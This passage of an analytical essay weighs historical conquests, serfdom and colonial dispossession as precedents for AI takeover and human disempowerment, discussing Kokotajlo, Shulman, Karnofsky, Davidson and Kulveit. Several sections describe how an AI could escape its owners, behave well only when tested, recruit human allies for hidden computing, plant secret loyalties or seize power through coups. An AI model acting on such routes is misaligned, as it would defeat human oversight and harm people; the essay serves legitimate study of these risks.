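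Kokotajlo pointed out that Albuquerque had no help from disease. He also argued that even if an epidemic had made an empire 90 per cent weaker, a force that had been ten thousand times too small would still have been a thousand times too small. Barnett replied that power does not shrink in proportion to population. An empire that loses nine-tenths of its people also loses commanders, harvests and any confidence that orders will reach those meant to carry them out, so it may hardly function.

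Persuaded by the criticism, Kokotajlo added the words "In times of chaos & disruption, at least" to his conclusion, but he later withdrew them after reading what he called three giant history books. He concluded that Cortés had ruled in Mexico for months before smallpox arrived, and that the disease also killed many Tlaxcalans, including some of their leaders. He put Cortés's chance of winning without the disease at well over 10 per cent and possibly over 50 per cent.

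This reply is only partly convincing. The evidence for Moctezuma's captivity comes mostly from Spanish accounts, and the historian Matthew Restall has argued that Cortés had much less control over him than he claimed. The Spaniards also lost the city before smallpox reached it and took it afterwards. In Peru, Kokotajlo accepted that disease had reduced the number of Inca troops and started the civil war. The caveat fits both American conquests, and he should have kept it. It does not weaken his argument much, because civil wars, epidemics and disputed successions are common enough that a patient conqueror can wait for one.

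Kokotajlo read, among other books, William Prescott's nineteenth-century history of the two conquests. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) explains that historians have spent decades trying to escape Prescott's influence. Prescott told the story through a few remarkable Europeans and gave native people secondary roles. His books could correct Kokotajlo on many facts, but they were unlikely to challenge the idea that a few hundred Spaniards conquered Mexico.

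### Whose conquest it was

In a review of Stefan Rinke's *Conquistadors and Aztecs* (2023), Dyck calls it misleading to ask how so few Spaniards beat such large empires, because most of the people who beat the Aztecs were not Spanish. Rinke treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the end of a larger war among the peoples of Mexico. The Tlaxcalans and Totonacs joined the Spaniards because it suited their own aims. Restall now regrets using the phrase "native allies" in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), because local leaders often started these alliances and the Spaniards joined them.

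Under Kokotajlo's own model, most of the soldiers will be local, and he estimated that native allies made up 98 per cent of Cortés's army. But if the Tlaxcalans and the Spaniards were using each other equally, nobody in 1521 could have been certain who had won. The Spaniards came to dominate their allies later, breaking treaties they had signed when they still needed help. The allies faced a commitment problem, since nothing could bind the Spaniards to keep their promises once they were stronger.

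Even then the Spaniards did not control everything. Restall's "myth of completion" is the mistaken belief that they finished conquering the Americas within a few years. The Spaniards ruled through local nobles, collected tribute much as the Aztecs had, and relied on Mexican soldiers to conquer neighbouring regions. Tlaxcala kept special privileges for its help. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697.

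When a commenter on *Predictions/questions about conquistadors* raised similar points, Kokotajlo replied that the moment to look for was when native people lost any realistic chance of driving the Spaniards out, rather than when the Spaniards gained full control. He thought this moment mattered most even if the worst consequences took another century to arrive. This is a good definition of a point of no return, and it suits his worry about AI. It also makes the claim harder to test, because historians would have to judge which rebellions could have succeeded. Manco Inca's siege of Cuzco came close to succeeding, which suggests that Peru had not reached that point in 1533.

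The political scientist J. C. Sharman raises a more serious problem with the Portuguese case. In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), he argues that Europeans had no general military advantage over the large Asian and African states before the late eighteenth century. Europeans survived in Asia largely by deferring to these states, finding local partners and keeping to the sea, which the great land empires cared much less about. Chinese fleets beat the Portuguese in 1521 and 1522. Albuquerque's forts were a nuisance to merchants but gave him little control over India's rulers.

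Albuquerque's thousand men took well-defended cities far from home and kept them, which is still surprising, but the cities were ports, and taking them did not subjugate a large society. His case supported Kokotajlo's argument because disease did not help him. Without it, the argument depends on two American conquests in which disease may have mattered a great deal.

### The choice of cases

Kokotajlo expected the objection that anyone who searches history for small forces that won will find some. He argued that a few lucky or brilliant conquerors might appear anywhere, but that three from the same part of Europe within thirty years must have shared some advantage. He had never heard of Albuquerque when he began the post. He predicted that a third such conqueror would exist, looked for one and found Albuquerque the same day.

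Kokotajlo's successful prediction is some evidence, but he was looking for a conqueror who had succeeded. When someone at his talk asked about failures, he guessed that between six and twelve other parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. If there were fourteen expeditions in all and two conquered empires, the success rate was 14 per cent. Kokotajlo would object that most of those parties never reached an empire, and that the Spaniards won both times they did, a rate of 100 per cent. Which rate is right depends on whether finding something worth conquering is part of the task.

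The more relevant failures include Francisco Hernández de Córdoba's landing in Yucatán in 1517 with about 110 men, roughly half of whom Maya warriors killed. The Spaniards then needed about twenty years of campaigns to take most of the peninsula, which had no emperor to capture and no single capital. Albuquerque failed at Calicut as well as Aden. Pizarro learned from Cortés, so their victories are not independent evidence. Such conquests may still be possible occasionally, but the three successful ones can't be used to estimate how often an attempt works.

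### From conquistadors to AI

Kokotajlo thought an AI takeover could begin as a war between humans in which one side had AI advisers, and that many people were wrong to picture a war between humans and robots. The side with the advisers would win, and by the end the advisers would be giving the orders while obedient humans put down the rest. This might not require any new physical technology. Better software for aiming weapons, piloting drones, breaking into computers and writing propaganda could be enough. The AI systems would not have to be united either, since the conquistadors were not.

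In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman made a similar argument from the conquistadors. He said an AI system that had escaped its owners' control could offer advanced technology to a country that had fallen behind its rivals, in return for buildings, workers and computers, and could threaten countries that refused. Human factions pursuing their own interests would then carry out most of the subjugation of humanity, as the Aztecs' enemies did for Cortés. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, doubted that any government would be stupid enough to accept. Shulman answered that each might fear that another would accept first.

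Patel also suggested that AI systems might be more dangerous than human colonizers, who usually wanted the people of a colony alive because much of its value came from them. Shulman thought this depended on how united the AI systems were. A faction that fought humanity might weaken itself and leave its AI rivals better off. But the threat of mutual destruction might deter AI less than it deters people, because a system might not care how many copies of itself a war destroyed, as long as a few survived with the machines needed to rebuild.

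Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI could defeat humanity without being any cleverer than people. Training a large AI system takes far more computing power than running it. Using a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky estimated that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That many copies would equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. They could then earn money and pay for more copies.

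Karnofsky's argument is often mentioned alongside Kokotajlo's, but it doesn't depend on a precedent for a small force beating a large one, because it involves hundreds of millions of AI copies with the abilities of skilled workers. It works only if the copies share an aim that their owners don't notice or can't change, and find somewhere to run where people can't switch them off. Karnofsky assumed the shared aim for the sake of argument, and suggested that the copies might find a safe place to run by recruiting human allies to rent property and computers for them.

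The economist James Miller draws a more hopeful lesson from Cortés. Spain's power in the Americas was growing, so waiting would have improved the odds of conquest. Cortés attacked early to get there before another Spaniard did, and he nearly lost everything. Miller argues that competing AI factions might also strike before they were strong enough to be sure of winning. Humans might therefore defeat the first attempt, particularly if they could set the factions against one another. A faction might also need human help, which a single dominant system would not need.

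In 2026 Miller published a much longer catalogue of historical analogies, written with extensive help from AI. It covers the Normans in England, the Bolsheviks in 1917, the Manchu conquest of China and the East India Company, as well as less obvious comparisons such as Bismarck, cancer and the computer worm Stuxnet. Its range makes it a useful source of ideas, but it lists successful takeovers, so it has the same weakness as Kokotajlo's three cases. Some of its examples are also evidence against the view. One is Sam Altman's return as head of OpenAI in 2023, five days after its board dismissed him. He returned because most of the staff threatened to resign and Microsoft backed him, so his power depended on people who could have withheld their support.

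Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), use the Aztecs to argue that people facing a more advanced opponent cannot foresee its weapons. An Aztec who had never seen a gun could not have guessed that a stick might kill from a distance. This supports Kokotajlo less than it seems to, because he ranked guns below horses and steel and thought modest advantages were enough. The Aztecs also learned to deal with some unfamiliar weapons after a few costly battles, so their experience is better evidence that surprise is dangerous at first than that a weaker side can never adapt.

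### How an AI system would differ from a human conqueror

The most obvious difference is that people can copy software. Cortés could not turn 500 Spaniards into 5,000, so he had to find allies and keep them. In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman describes going from millions of human scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs to "billions and trillions" of AI ones. If the copies worked together, an AI conqueror could grow without recruiting the people it defeated, and could often work faster than its opponents. It might also avoid some of the limits that Kokotajlo thought had stopped empires from growing, since its copies would share a language and could exchange messages almost instantly.

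AI systems would also have far more information about their opponents than Cortés had about his. He relied on rumours when he invaded Mexico. Today's systems learn from a vast amount of human writing, which includes most of what historians know about how people form alliances and betray them.

But humans build and train AI systems, whereas the Aztecs had no part in training Cortés. Shulman points out that developers can put a system in situations where even a slight tendency to cheat or seize power would show, then adjust its training. They can do this thousands of times before the system has any power. Moctezuma had good intelligence about the Spaniards from the time they reached his territory, but he could not test how they would behave inside his capital before he let them in. The tests work less well if a system can tell when it is being tested, because it can then behave well only during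 the tests.

People also own the computers that AI systems run on. After Cortés lost Tenochtitlan, he could still get food and shelter from the Tlaxcalans, but an AI system that loses its chips and electricity stops running. Shulman thought an AI system would be most vulnerable early on, when it relied on large server farms that people could easily find and attack. This protects people only while the owners know that something is wrong and are willing to act, so Shulman expected a takeover to begin in secret if possible.

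## The view that AI could end the need for human cooperation

According to the third view of the precedents, even harsh rulers left other people some power because they needed them, as Cortés needed the Tlaxcalans and planters needed slaves. Rulers relied on others to grow food, pay taxes and fight, so they had to offer something in return, or at least stop short of ruining them. If machines could do the work, bring in the revenue and supply the force, rulers would lose this reason for restraint, and the history of human rule would be a poor guide to what came next.

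The political theorist Hannah Arendt made an early version of this argument about soldiers in *Reflections on Violence* (1969), an essay she later expanded into the book *On Violence*. She wrote that no government had ever rested on violence alone, since even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. Only robot soldiers could change this, she thought, by letting "one man with a pushbutton" destroy whomever he pleased. She quoted a forecast that robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years", which was far too early.

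Arendt used "power" for what people have when they act together, so power depends on numbers, while violence depends on weapons. A ruler with a robot army would have only violence and no power by her definition, but a great deal of power by Emerson's. Both would agree that the ruler no longer needed anyone's support.

Arendt's evidence came from revolutions. Governments have always had far better weapons than rebels, but the advantage lasts only while soldiers obey. In Hungary in 1956, weapons changed hands within hours. During the 1968 protests in France, President de Gaulle left Paris to see his generals, and Arendt points out that he had to win their support with concessions because commands weren't enough. She even applied the argument to slavery. Slaves outnumbered their masters, so she thought the masters ruled mainly by sticking together.

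Drones still need people to build, program and maintain them. The Arendt scholar Roger Berkowitz accepts this in Amor Mundi's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), but thinks it protects people very little, because an electrician can justify servicing a machine more easily than a secret policeman can justify an arrest. In *Artificial Intelligence and Total Domination* (2022), he credited Arendt with seeing how useful AI would be to regimes that rely on violence, though her remark covered only soldiers.

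A ruler also needs workers. Arendt thought Stalin's successors relaxed the terror because they realised that more of it would paralyse the whole country. Terror was a good defence against rebellion, but it could not make people run an economy well. A ruler with robot soldiers would still face this limit unless machines also did the work.

### What a general strike would cost

Suppose a ruler has an income of 100 units a year, of which people produce 90 and machines 10. A year-long general strike would cost the ruler 90 units, so the ruler would concede at most 90 to end it. If machines take over most of the work and people produce only 10 units, the same strike would cost 10, and the ruler would concede at most 10. The strikers would then have much less bargaining power, even if they were as numerous, brave and well organised as before.

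People lose power in this example because machines replace them, not because machines produce a lot. If machines had instead added 800 units to the ruler's income while people went on producing 90, the ruler would still lose 90 in a strike. If the ruler had enough idle machines to replace everyone immediately, the ruler would lose almost nothing in a strike, even though people were still doing most of the work.

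The ruler can also crush the strike. If that costs 30 in soldiers' pay and damage, the ruler won't concede more than 30, even when the workers produce 90. Robot soldiers might cut the cost to 5. They could therefore weaken workers' bargaining power before machines replace any of them, while the ruler still badly needs their labor.

A ruler who needs nothing from people may still treat them generously, but they have no means of insisting on it.

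This loss has happened before on a smaller scale. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, mentions the Japanese samurai, expert swordsmen who were no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles and artillery. The new government ended the samurai's stipends in 1876, and its conscripts put down the largest samurai revolt the next year. But the government now needed the conscripts, just as the farmers of Sedaka needed someone to drive the combine harvesters. In cases like these, rulers and employers stopped needing one group of people by relying on another instead, and no ruler has yet managed without people altogether.

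### When scarce workers lost their freedom

Rulers who were short of workers have often responded by forcing people to work, so people do not necessarily do best when rulers need them most.

In *The Causes of Slavery* (1969), the economist Evsey Domar tried to explain why Russian peasants, who were free before 1550, were serfs a hundred years later. He argued that Moscow was fighting long wars and couldn't pay its soldiers out of taxes, so it gave them estates to live off. Meanwhile its conquests along the Volga opened up better land, and peasants left central Russia to farm it, leaving the soldiers with too few people to work their estates.

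If a peasant family can grow 100 sacks of grain on free land, it won't accept less than 100 to work for a landowner, who then earns nothing. Banning peasants from owning land barely helps the landowner, because landowners then compete for workers and bid wages back up to nearly 100. But if the government forbids peasants to move, the competition stops, and the landowner can leave the family 50 sacks to live on and take the rest. Domar concluded that a country can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work, but never all three.

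He admitted that free land does not produce serfdom unless a government is willing to impose it. In Russia, the largest landowners wanted peasants to remain free to move so that they could lure them away from smaller estates, but the smaller landowners won.

Domar's hypothesis fails for England after the Black Death of 1348, when workers became very scarce yet serfdom declined. Domar guessed that landowners could not agree on what to ask of the government, since those who had lost the most peasants hoped to attract peasants from other estates. Other historians thought that scarcity itself had helped the peasants. *Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion* (2018), a column by the economic historians Alexander Klein and Sheilagh Ogilvie reposted on Naked Capitalism, summarises the argument that peasants could leave for vacant farms or town workshops after the plague. Robert Brenner rejected both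 explanations and argued that the outcome depended on how strong lords and peasants were as classes.

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) shows how a shortage of workers can either increase or reduce coercion. When workers are scarce, their products sell for more, so an employer gains more by forcing them to work hard. But scarce workers also have better alternatives, which makes them harder to hold. In the model, scarcity increases coercion if and only if it raises the price of what workers produce by more than it improves their alternatives.

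In *Was Domar Right?*, Klein and Ogilvie used this framework to study 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757. On balance, lords used more coercion where labour was scarcer relative to land, although the effect weakened as land became more plentiful. All these villages belonged to one serf society, so the result helps explain how harsh serfdom was, but not why some countries had none. Forced labour still exists, and at least 27.6 million people were subject to it in 2021, according to an estimate cited in *Contagious Coercion* (Raster, 2023), a study of plagues and serfdom in the Baltic.

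The stronger side's need for labour therefore gives the weaker side some power, but also a reason for the stronger side to take away its freedom. If AI replaced human labour, it could remove both that power and the reason for coercion. Domar described a similar outcome in societies where the population kept growing. As wages fell towards subsistence, a free worker came to cost little more than a slave, so landowners no longer had a reason to own people. Workers became free "provided they stay poor", and landowners lived on rent.

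Cheap AI workers would add to the supply of labour much as population growth did. But human workers need at least a subsistence wage to survive, and a machine might cost less than that to run. People who had to compete with such machines might be free like the poor in Domar's account but, unlike them, have no work.

### How whole societies could stop needing people

A loss of this kind wouldn't require a tyrant. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because none of them can run without people. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the need for people matters more and is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that could run without them.

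In the United States, about 60 per cent of output pays for labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of GDP. Firms pay workers, who spend their wages on what they want, so firms make those things. If AI does the work, the wages stop. Individual firms may regret this but have little choice, because a company that insists on human decisions will lose business to one that lets faster and cheaper AI systems decide. Employers and students will also stop investing in skills they expect machines to have soon, which makes people easier to replace.

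People might still grow richer for a while, through shares or government payments, even as they had less say in economic decisions. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford necessities, even though the economy as a whole is booming.

States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The need for skilled workers and willing armies encouraged governments to educate children and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state that lives on AI profits to a "rentier state", such as one that lives on oil revenue and can ignore its taxpayers. AI would reduce a state's dependence on people more than oil does, since it could also detect protests before they began and replace police officers who might refuse orders. Elections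 might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to advise them and draft their laws, and would lose less by disappointing voters.

The argument about culture is less familiar. Harmful ideologies have always needed human followers, and one that ruins its followers tends to die out with them or lose ground to healthier rivals. AI systems that create and pass on ideas could keep such an ideology alive without human believers, so there would be less to limit the harm it did.

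Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that people could use one of these systems to repair another. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and distributed the money, citizens would have an income again, but they would depend on the government for it. The state would gain power over them because it would no longer need their taxes.

People as a whole could lose control in this way even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so training obedient AI would not be enough to prevent it. This leaves open whether people would notice in time to reverse the process.

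The argument better explains why states keep their people alive and working than why they give them rights. The Soviet Union needed millions of workers and soldiers but gave them little say in how it was run. Kulveit and colleagues accept that autocracies depend on people too, but say that the threat of a revolt or coup prevented the worst abuses. They reason mainly from incentives and do not estimate how much influence people would lose if machines took over a given share of the work.

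### Coups without soldiers

A small group could benefit from the same change much sooner. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought start from Arendt's observation that even dictators rely on other people. Anyone attempting a coup needs soldiers who will obey or at least stand aside. In August 1991 hardliners tried to remove the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the attempt collapsed within three days.

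Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways AI could remove the need for human cooperation. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey nobody else. Someone at an AI company could secretly train its systems to serve one person, and those systems might pass this loyalty on to others they helped build. Or a small group with sole access to much better AI could use it to plan, break into computers and design weapons faster than anyone could respond.

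Such a coup would require much less automation than the economic argument does, because the plotters would need to replace only enough soldiers and officials to seize and hold power.

The authors recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check the systems for secret loyalties, and give several institutions access to the most capable ones. A system that refused an unlawful order would be doing what the Soviet troops did in 1991. But people would depend on machines to judge which orders were lawful, and on developers not to have trained the systems to make an exception for them.

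### Colonised peoples as a precedent

Carvalho worries more about the people who will own AI than about AI itself. A feudal lord needed his peasants' harvest and lived among stewards, clerks, butchers and blacksmiths, and custom obliged him to protect the people who worked for him. An owner of capable robots might need none of these people.

Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today it has to employ workers, sell cars, pay taxes and buy what it wants with the profits. If it converted the factory to make robots that could farm, cook and clean, it could meet most of its needs without selling anything or hiring anyone, and the government would have no transactions to tax. The family would then have no material interest in paying for schools or a basic income for everyone else. Carvalho fears that, at the extreme, the elite might see no reason for other people to exist.

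Carvalho sees the closest precedent in what colonialism did to indigenous societies, especially after the conquests. Colonial governments took land and children, and attacked religious rituals, hunting and fishing. Communities lost the people who could have taught the old skills, and many of their members then struggled to keep up their former way of life or to join the new one.

He thinks AI could cause a similar collapse through education. Google DeepMind's AlphaCode program went from matching the median entrant in coding contests to beating 85 per cent of entrants. A student who hears this may decide not to learn to code. If many students do the same, the next group of programmers would be weaker, and the unchanged program might beat 95 per cent of them. Employers would then have more reason to use it, and students would have less reason to learn.

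Carvalho describes this as a worst case and thinks it unlikely. The comparison also has an important weakness, because colonial governments destroyed indigenous institutions by force after taking control, whereas students would decide for themselves what to learn. The colonial case shows that a society can lose its skills quickly, but it offers little evidence about whether the strong abandon people they no longer need. Wright's contrast between South Africa, where settlers relied on indigenous labour, and North America, where they did not, is better evidence on that question.

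Kulveit and colleagues draw a milder comparison, in which humanity could end up in much the same position as indigenous peoples in North America today. Modern tools have helped many of these peoples make more elaborate traditional art and share it more widely, so their cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever. Yet they have little influence on the countries around them.

### One country without the rest

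Countries also have some power over one another because they trade. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether the country leading in AI could grow so large that the others no longer mattered. This would give it what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. The country would not have to attack anyone to gain this advantage. Davidson calls the argument speculative.

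Modern economies have grown roughly exponentially. If two countries both double their output every thirty years, one that starts 10 per cent larger will stay 10 per cent larger. Davidson thinks growth could keep accelerating after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI and robots able to do all human cognitive and physical work. A country could then use its output to build more AI and robots, which would produce more output. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

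In his simplest model a country's output at time t is Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is its output at the start and k sets the pace. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so larger economies grow faster. With k equal to 1, a leader that starts at 1/10 has an output of 1/(10 − t), and a follower that starts at 1/11 has 1/(11 − t). If t counts years, they pull apart like this:

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
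|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 9.99 | 100.00 | 0.99 | 101 |

The follower stays exactly one year behind the leader. That delay leaves its output about a tenth below the leader's at the start and 99 per cent below by the end.

The formula gives the leader infinite output in year 10, so growth must slow before then. If both economies stopped growing at an output of 100, the follower would reach that level a year after the leader. The leader would have only that year to make its dominance permanent. Davidson suggests it might do so by claiming resources in space, since only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

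Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and if the countries that produce the other three-quarters traded among themselves, they would be the larger economy and would outgrow the United States. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output, either alone or with allies. Davidson thinks this is plausible, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

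No country makes everything it needs, and advanced chips especially depend on suppliers in many places. Davidson supposes that a complete break in trade might temporarily cut everyone's output to a third. The leading country would still have the largest share of output, and it would soon recover if its economy was doubling every year or faster. It might not have to stop trading, since a credible threat to do so could win it very good terms.

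Davidson is much less sure about the effect of rivals copying the leader's technology. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades, partly by adopting technology that already existed. Rivals can learn from an AI system's answers, take apart a robot or steal designs. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are, so German factories might end up building the new robots. Preventing this would mean blocking many profitable sales. Davidson concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to keep its technology to itself. Either an alliance against authoritarian countries or a small group that had seized power in a coup might make that effort.

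Davidson deliberately leaves out military intervention, which could change the result. In year 9 the leader is only twice the size of the follower, and the follower can predict what will happen the next year. If the follower had nuclear weapons, it could threaten to use them unless the leader slowed down or shared its technology. The leader might promise to respect other countries' independence, but those countries would face the same commitment problem as Cortés's allies.

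### What people might still be able to withhold

The theory of comparative advantage gives economists a standard reason to expect that people would keep some work even if AI were better at everything. It holds that each party should do the work for which it gives up the least. For example, an hour of computing might do ten hours' worth of human bookkeeping or earn £200 designing drugs. Using it for bookkeeping would mean giving up the £200, so it would be cheaper to hire human bookkeepers at any wage below £20 an hour.

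This works as long as computers are scarce. If their owners build so many that the best other use of an hour of computing earns only £10, nobody will pay a bookkeeper more than £1. Both sides would still gain from the work at some wage, but that wage might not be enough to live on. Carvalho adds that the theory takes people's skills as given, although people may stop acquiring skills once machines have overtaken them.

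Workers can also have jobs without having much power. An employer who pays a bookkeeper £19 an hour when a computer would cost £20 loses only £1 an hour if the bookkeeper quits. Bookkeepers acting together would have more power, because replacing them all would take computers away from increasingly valuable work.

AI systems also depend on people for chips and electricity. Carvalho wrote in early 2025 that one company, TSMC, made 92 per cent of the world's most advanced processors in Taiwan, and that only ASML, a Dutch company, made the machines needed to print them. Workers at these companies could do far more damage by striking than most people could. A strike at a chip factory would not switch off the chips already in use, but one at a power station could stop a data centre once its backup supply ran out. This power belongs to a small number of specialists, whom a ruler could pay well,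 as La Boétie's tyrant paid his favourites. They would also lose it if robots learned to do their jobs.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect all of this to happen slowly, if at all. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that new technology changes society only as fast as people and organisations can adapt to it. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign them around it. Their claim is about adoption, so rapid progress in what AI can do doesn't refute it. They also expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI, which would leave people in control.

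Kulveit and colleagues would reply that competition punishes firms for careful supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor think careless firms often lose. In the self-driving car business, Uber and Cruise gave up after serious accidents, while the more cautious Waymo kept expanding. This is a good reply where accidents are visible and the public blames the company, but it is weaker for something like a bank's lending decisions, where handing control to AI may cause no obvious harm. Slow adoption would give people more time to respond, but it would not restore their power if machines eventually replaced them.

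Votes and legal rights don't depend directly on labour. Pensioners no longer work and can hardly strike, yet in many democracies they are among the voters politicians least want to offend. Citizens who had lost their jobs to AI could use their votes to tax its owners. But this works only if officials, judges and police carry out the result of the vote. They do so partly because they are citizens themselves and would have trouble with their colleagues and neighbours if they refused. AI systems in the same posts would uphold the law only if someone had trained them to put it above their owner's instructions.

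Oil states are the closest thing to a test of this view, because their governments need little from taxpayers. Michael Ross (2001) found that countries with a lot of oil tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to cause dictatorship. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that rights can survive when a government no longer needs most of its people's taxes, though Norway still relies on its people for nearly everything else, including its police and army.

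## How complete and how lasting domination has been

Some conquerors have wanted a people's land but had little use for the people. Their victims are the closest human parallel to a humanity that AI no longer needs. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, the Aboriginal Tasmanians, the Bandanese of what is now Indonesia and the Dzungars of Central Asia all lost most of their people or their homeland to such conquerors within a few decades. All four peoples have living descendants, though writers have often described them as extinct.

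### The Moriori

The Moriori lived about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand and had given up war centuries before anyone invaded them. According to their traditions, a leader named Nunuku stopped a battle between related tribes and forbade killing. Men could still fight with wooden staffs but had to stop when anyone bled. In the New Zealand Government's *Moriori Deed of Settlement Historical Claims*, Moriori describe how fathers passed the law on to their sons. A father would take an old weapon from the altar and explain its former use, and his son would put it back.

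In 1835 about 900 Māori from the Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama tribes arrived on a crowded European ship. They wanted somewhere to live because wars on the mainland had pushed them out of Taranaki, their home region. The voyage had left them weak, and the Moriori nursed them back to health. According to Te Ara, New Zealand's official online encyclopedia, about 1,000 Moriori men held a council once the newcomers' intentions became clear. The younger men wanted to fight, since Moriori outnumbered the invaders two to one. The elders answered that Nunuku's law was a covenant with the gods, and their view prevailed.

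The invaders killed about 300 Moriori and enslaved most of the others. The Waitangi Tribunal, a commission that investigates claims against the New Zealand government under its 1840 treaty with Māori chiefs, later examined their treatment. According to the NZ Herald, it found that the invaders forced Moriori into "extreme labour", killed them at whim for a time, and forbade them to marry or have children. Moriori elders recorded 1,561 deaths between 1835 and 1863. Only 101 Moriori remained in 1862, out of about 1,700 at the time of the invasion. Those deaths alone would have reduced the population to about 140, so hardly any children can have grown up to replace the dead.

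Most of the deaths were not violent. In 1862 the elders listed 226 people killed by the invaders and 1,366 who had died of "despair". European diseases caused many of the deaths attributed to despair.

The Moriori could not escape by sea. The islands had no trees large enough for an ocean-going canoe, and the boats they built from flax stalks and kelp were meant for trips of up to about 20 miles. In principle they could appeal to Britain, which annexed the islands in 1842, but Maui Solomon (2019), in *Moriori*, writes that the Crown knew what was happening and did nothing. After the elders petitioned the governor in 1862, a magistrate proclaimed the slaves free in 1863.

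Moriori regained little of their land after they were freed. In 1870 a court awarded 97.3 per cent of it to Ngāti Mutunga under a rule that favoured whoever had occupied it in 1840, although nearly all of Ngāti Mutunga had returned to Taranaki by the time of the ruling. The Tribunal concluded that Moriori should have received at least half, according to Waatea News (2019).

The Moriori were almost totally subjugated for 28 years. They could have fought at the start, but afterwards they could not leave, and nobody would listen to them. Moriori reject the description "conquered people" because they kept their covenant and never gave up their connection to the land. They kept both even though almost nothing they did in those years could change how the invaders treated them.

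### The Aboriginal Tasmanians

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the Australian mainland more than ten thousand years ago, and its people had no contact with outsiders until Europeans came. Estimates of the Aboriginal population when British colonists settled in 1803 range from about 3,000 to 15,000, and most historians favour the lower half. The colony was small for twenty years, but then sheep farmers spread across the eastern grasslands, where Aboriginal people hunted, and the two sides went to war.

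Nicholas Clements's *The Black War* (2014) describes how small Aboriginal bands attacked farms by day and colonists attacked Aboriginal camps by night. Aboriginal fighters killed more than 200 colonists between the mid-1820s and the early 1830s. Colonists killed at least 600 Aboriginal people, though nobody kept a proper count. In 1830 the governor sent about 2,200 men in a line across the settled districts to drive out the remaining bands. The men killed two Aboriginal people and captured two others.

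The surviving Aboriginal Tasmanians were too few to keep fighting for long. George Augustus Robinson, a builder the government had hired as a negotiator, persuaded most of them to stop in return for protection. By 1835 the government had sent about 200 to Flinders Island in Bass Strait, where most of them died of disease. It moved the last 47 to Oyster Cove, near Hobart, in 1847.

Yet a few of these exiles influenced the government's actions. In 1846 eight of them petitioned Queen Victoria about the official who ran the settlement, saying that they were free people who had given up their country by agreement and that the government had not kept its side. The official lost his post after an inquiry. The petitioners had no means of fighting and nothing the colony needed, so the appeal worked only because some people in London and Hobart cared how officials treated the exiles.

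### The Banda Islands

In the early seventeenth century, nearly all the world's nutmeg came from the Banda Islands. The Dutch East India Company had pressed Bandanese leaders into contracts to sell it only to the company, but they kept selling to Javanese, Malay and English traders. Early in 1621 the company's governor-general, Jan Pieterszoon Coen, landed with more than 1,600 Dutch soldiers and some Japanese mercenaries.

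His troops took the main island within days. Over the next few months they burned villages, executed 44 leading men and shipped about 800 people to Batavia, now Jakarta. Many others starved in the hills. Historians usually estimate that about 15,000 people lived on the islands before the invasion and perhaps 1,000 remained afterwards, but both figures are rough.

The company needed people to tend the nutmeg trees, but it could buy slaves elsewhere, so its need for labour did not protect the Bandanese. It divided the groves into 68 plots, gave them to Dutch planters and brought in slaves to work them.

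The Bandanese had looked for an ally, and the people of two outlying islands offered their allegiance to the English king. A few Englishmen held out on one of the islands until 1620, but the English and Dutch companies had agreed to cooperate in 1619, and the English did nothing effective to stop Coen. Some Bandanese had boats and knew the surrounding sea, so they escaped to the Kei Islands and Seram.

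### The Dzungars

The Dzungars were a numerous western Mongol people who ruled a large empire centred on what is now northern Xinjiang. They made their own cannon and had fought China's Qing dynasty on and off for about seventy years. When their ruler died in 1745, his heirs fought over the succession. Amursana, a noble who lost the struggle, asked the Qing for help. In 1755 he guided a Qing army into the country, where it met little resistance.

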